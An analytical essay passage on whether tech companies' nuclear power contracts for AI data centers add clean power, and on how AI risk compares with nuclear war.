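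The most solid agreements involve reactors that already run. Amazon and Google each signed a 20-year contract in October 2026, according to AlHasan AlSammarraie's *AI’s real bottleneck is electricity. Who will pay for it?* (2026), a nuclear-news repost of an Al Jazeera opinion piece. Amazon will take 690 megawatts from the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, including 190 megawatts of extra capacity due between 2030 and 2032. Google's contract is meant to add 890 megawatts through upgrades to existing reactors, and neither company is paying for a new one.

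Google's contract does better than Amazon's at adding new power, because about 500 of Amazon's megawatts are not additional. If other customers were using that electricity, another plant will have to replace it, quite possibly one that burns gas. The upgrades in the two contracts add about 1,080 megawatts of low-carbon power in total. But if new data centers use all of it, the upgrades will keep emissions from rising without reducing them.

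The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, studied the agreements that large American technology companies have announced since 2024. It found enthusiasm for nuclear power, but concluded that it was still unclear whether the companies were willing to risk large sums on it. That seems right, because buying electricity from a plant that has run for decades is a fairly safe investment and is little evidence that a company will pay for a type of reactor that nobody has yet operated commercially.

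### Is steady power worth the price?

Supporters of the deals can accept that nuclear electricity is expensive and still defend them, because data centers need power around the clock. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) explains that reactors provide what engineers call firm power, a consistent supply that doesn't depend on the weather. A comparison of average cost per unit of electricity leaves out the cost of the batteries, spare capacity or gas plant needed to keep the computers running on a windless night.

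A technology company may also be better able than most buyers to pay high prices for electricity. For a one-gigawatt data center that runs constantly, an extra $50 per megawatt-hour adds about $440 million a year to the electricity bill. But such a center costs tens of billions of dollars to build and equip, and its owner loses far more than $440 million a year if the chips sit idle. Early buyers who can afford high prices might also help reactor developers get past their first, most expensive units.

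Kathryn Huff, a former US assistant secretary for nuclear energy, warned in Fortune (2024) that if companies build data centers without adding clean power, the country risks "browning the grid," meaning that a larger share of its electricity will come from dirty sources. John Parsons of MIT similarly argued in the Washington Post's *Three Mile Island owner seeks taxpayer backing for Microsoft AI deal* that reopening Three Mile Island is in everyone's interest, because Microsoft's alternative to zero-carbon power is power from coal.

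This is a good argument for restarts and upgrades, which can add power within a few years. It is weaker for small modular reactors, since data centers that open before the reactors do will need another power source in the meantime. One example is Stargate, a project seeking $500 billion for AI data centers. In *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance*, the Carnegie Endowment notes that Stargate plans to use solar power, batteries, and a fleet of small reactors whose prototypes have not yet been built in the United States.

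The argument also assumes that the companies pay the high price themselves. But the owner of Three Mile Island sought taxpayer backing, and AlSammarraie writes that American households already pay more for electricity, partly because of projected demand from data centers that may never operate. If steady power is worth so much to Microsoft or Amazon, they should be able to buy it without passing the risk to the public.

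### AI beside nuclear war

In her 2023 essay, Stover attributed to others the view that AI is a threat on the scale of nuclear war, and placed it "at one extreme" of the fears about AI. That phrase doesn't rebut the view, and she offered no ranking of her own. Her later work as an editor doesn't provide one either. In December 2025 she selected articles by the magazine's newest writers, many of them on nuclear risk, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) presented as a sampling of their insights. Her selection of an article doesn't show that she agreed with it.

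In 2023, hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Jacob Coxon went further in September 2026 when resigning as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. "No other human activity poses this level of danger," Coxon wrote, adding that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Muldowney (2026) quotes the warning in *AI apocalypse now?* to dispute it. Muldowney thinks talk of a future apocalypse hides the harm AI is already doing, and suggests that companies may exaggerate the danger to shape regulation or sell security products.

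That suspicion is reasonable about a company but poorly suited to Coxon, who was leaving the industry and criticizing it. Still, sincere belief among the people building AI is only indirect evidence. They know the technology better than outsiders do, but nobody has experienced the event they fear, whereas everyone knows what a nuclear weapon does to a city.

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, whom the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes as security experts, object to the comparison for a different reason. In the Bulletin's *Today's AI Threat*, they argue that likening AI to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. They prefer the analogy of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and disrupt the climate and food supplies in ways that are hard to predict. They think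 AI is more likely to do damage through a cascade of disruptions, and point to disinformation, polarization and fake media that weaken a shared sense of reality.

Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack object to picturing AI as a bomb, but their objection doesn't settle how the risks rank. A nuclear winter could kill more people than the explosions that caused it, and the 2023 signatories never said that AI would strike suddenly. Still, of these positions, theirs is the closest to Stover's worry about chatbots, which was that people would lose the ability to agree on facts.

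The same worry can also connect AI directly to nuclear war. In an article listed in the same newsletter as Stover's selection, Héloïse Fayet argues that governments will have to manage both nuclear weapons and how people perceive and misperceive nuclear realities. A leader who believes a fake, AI-generated report of an attack could start a war, even if the AI had no control over any weapon.
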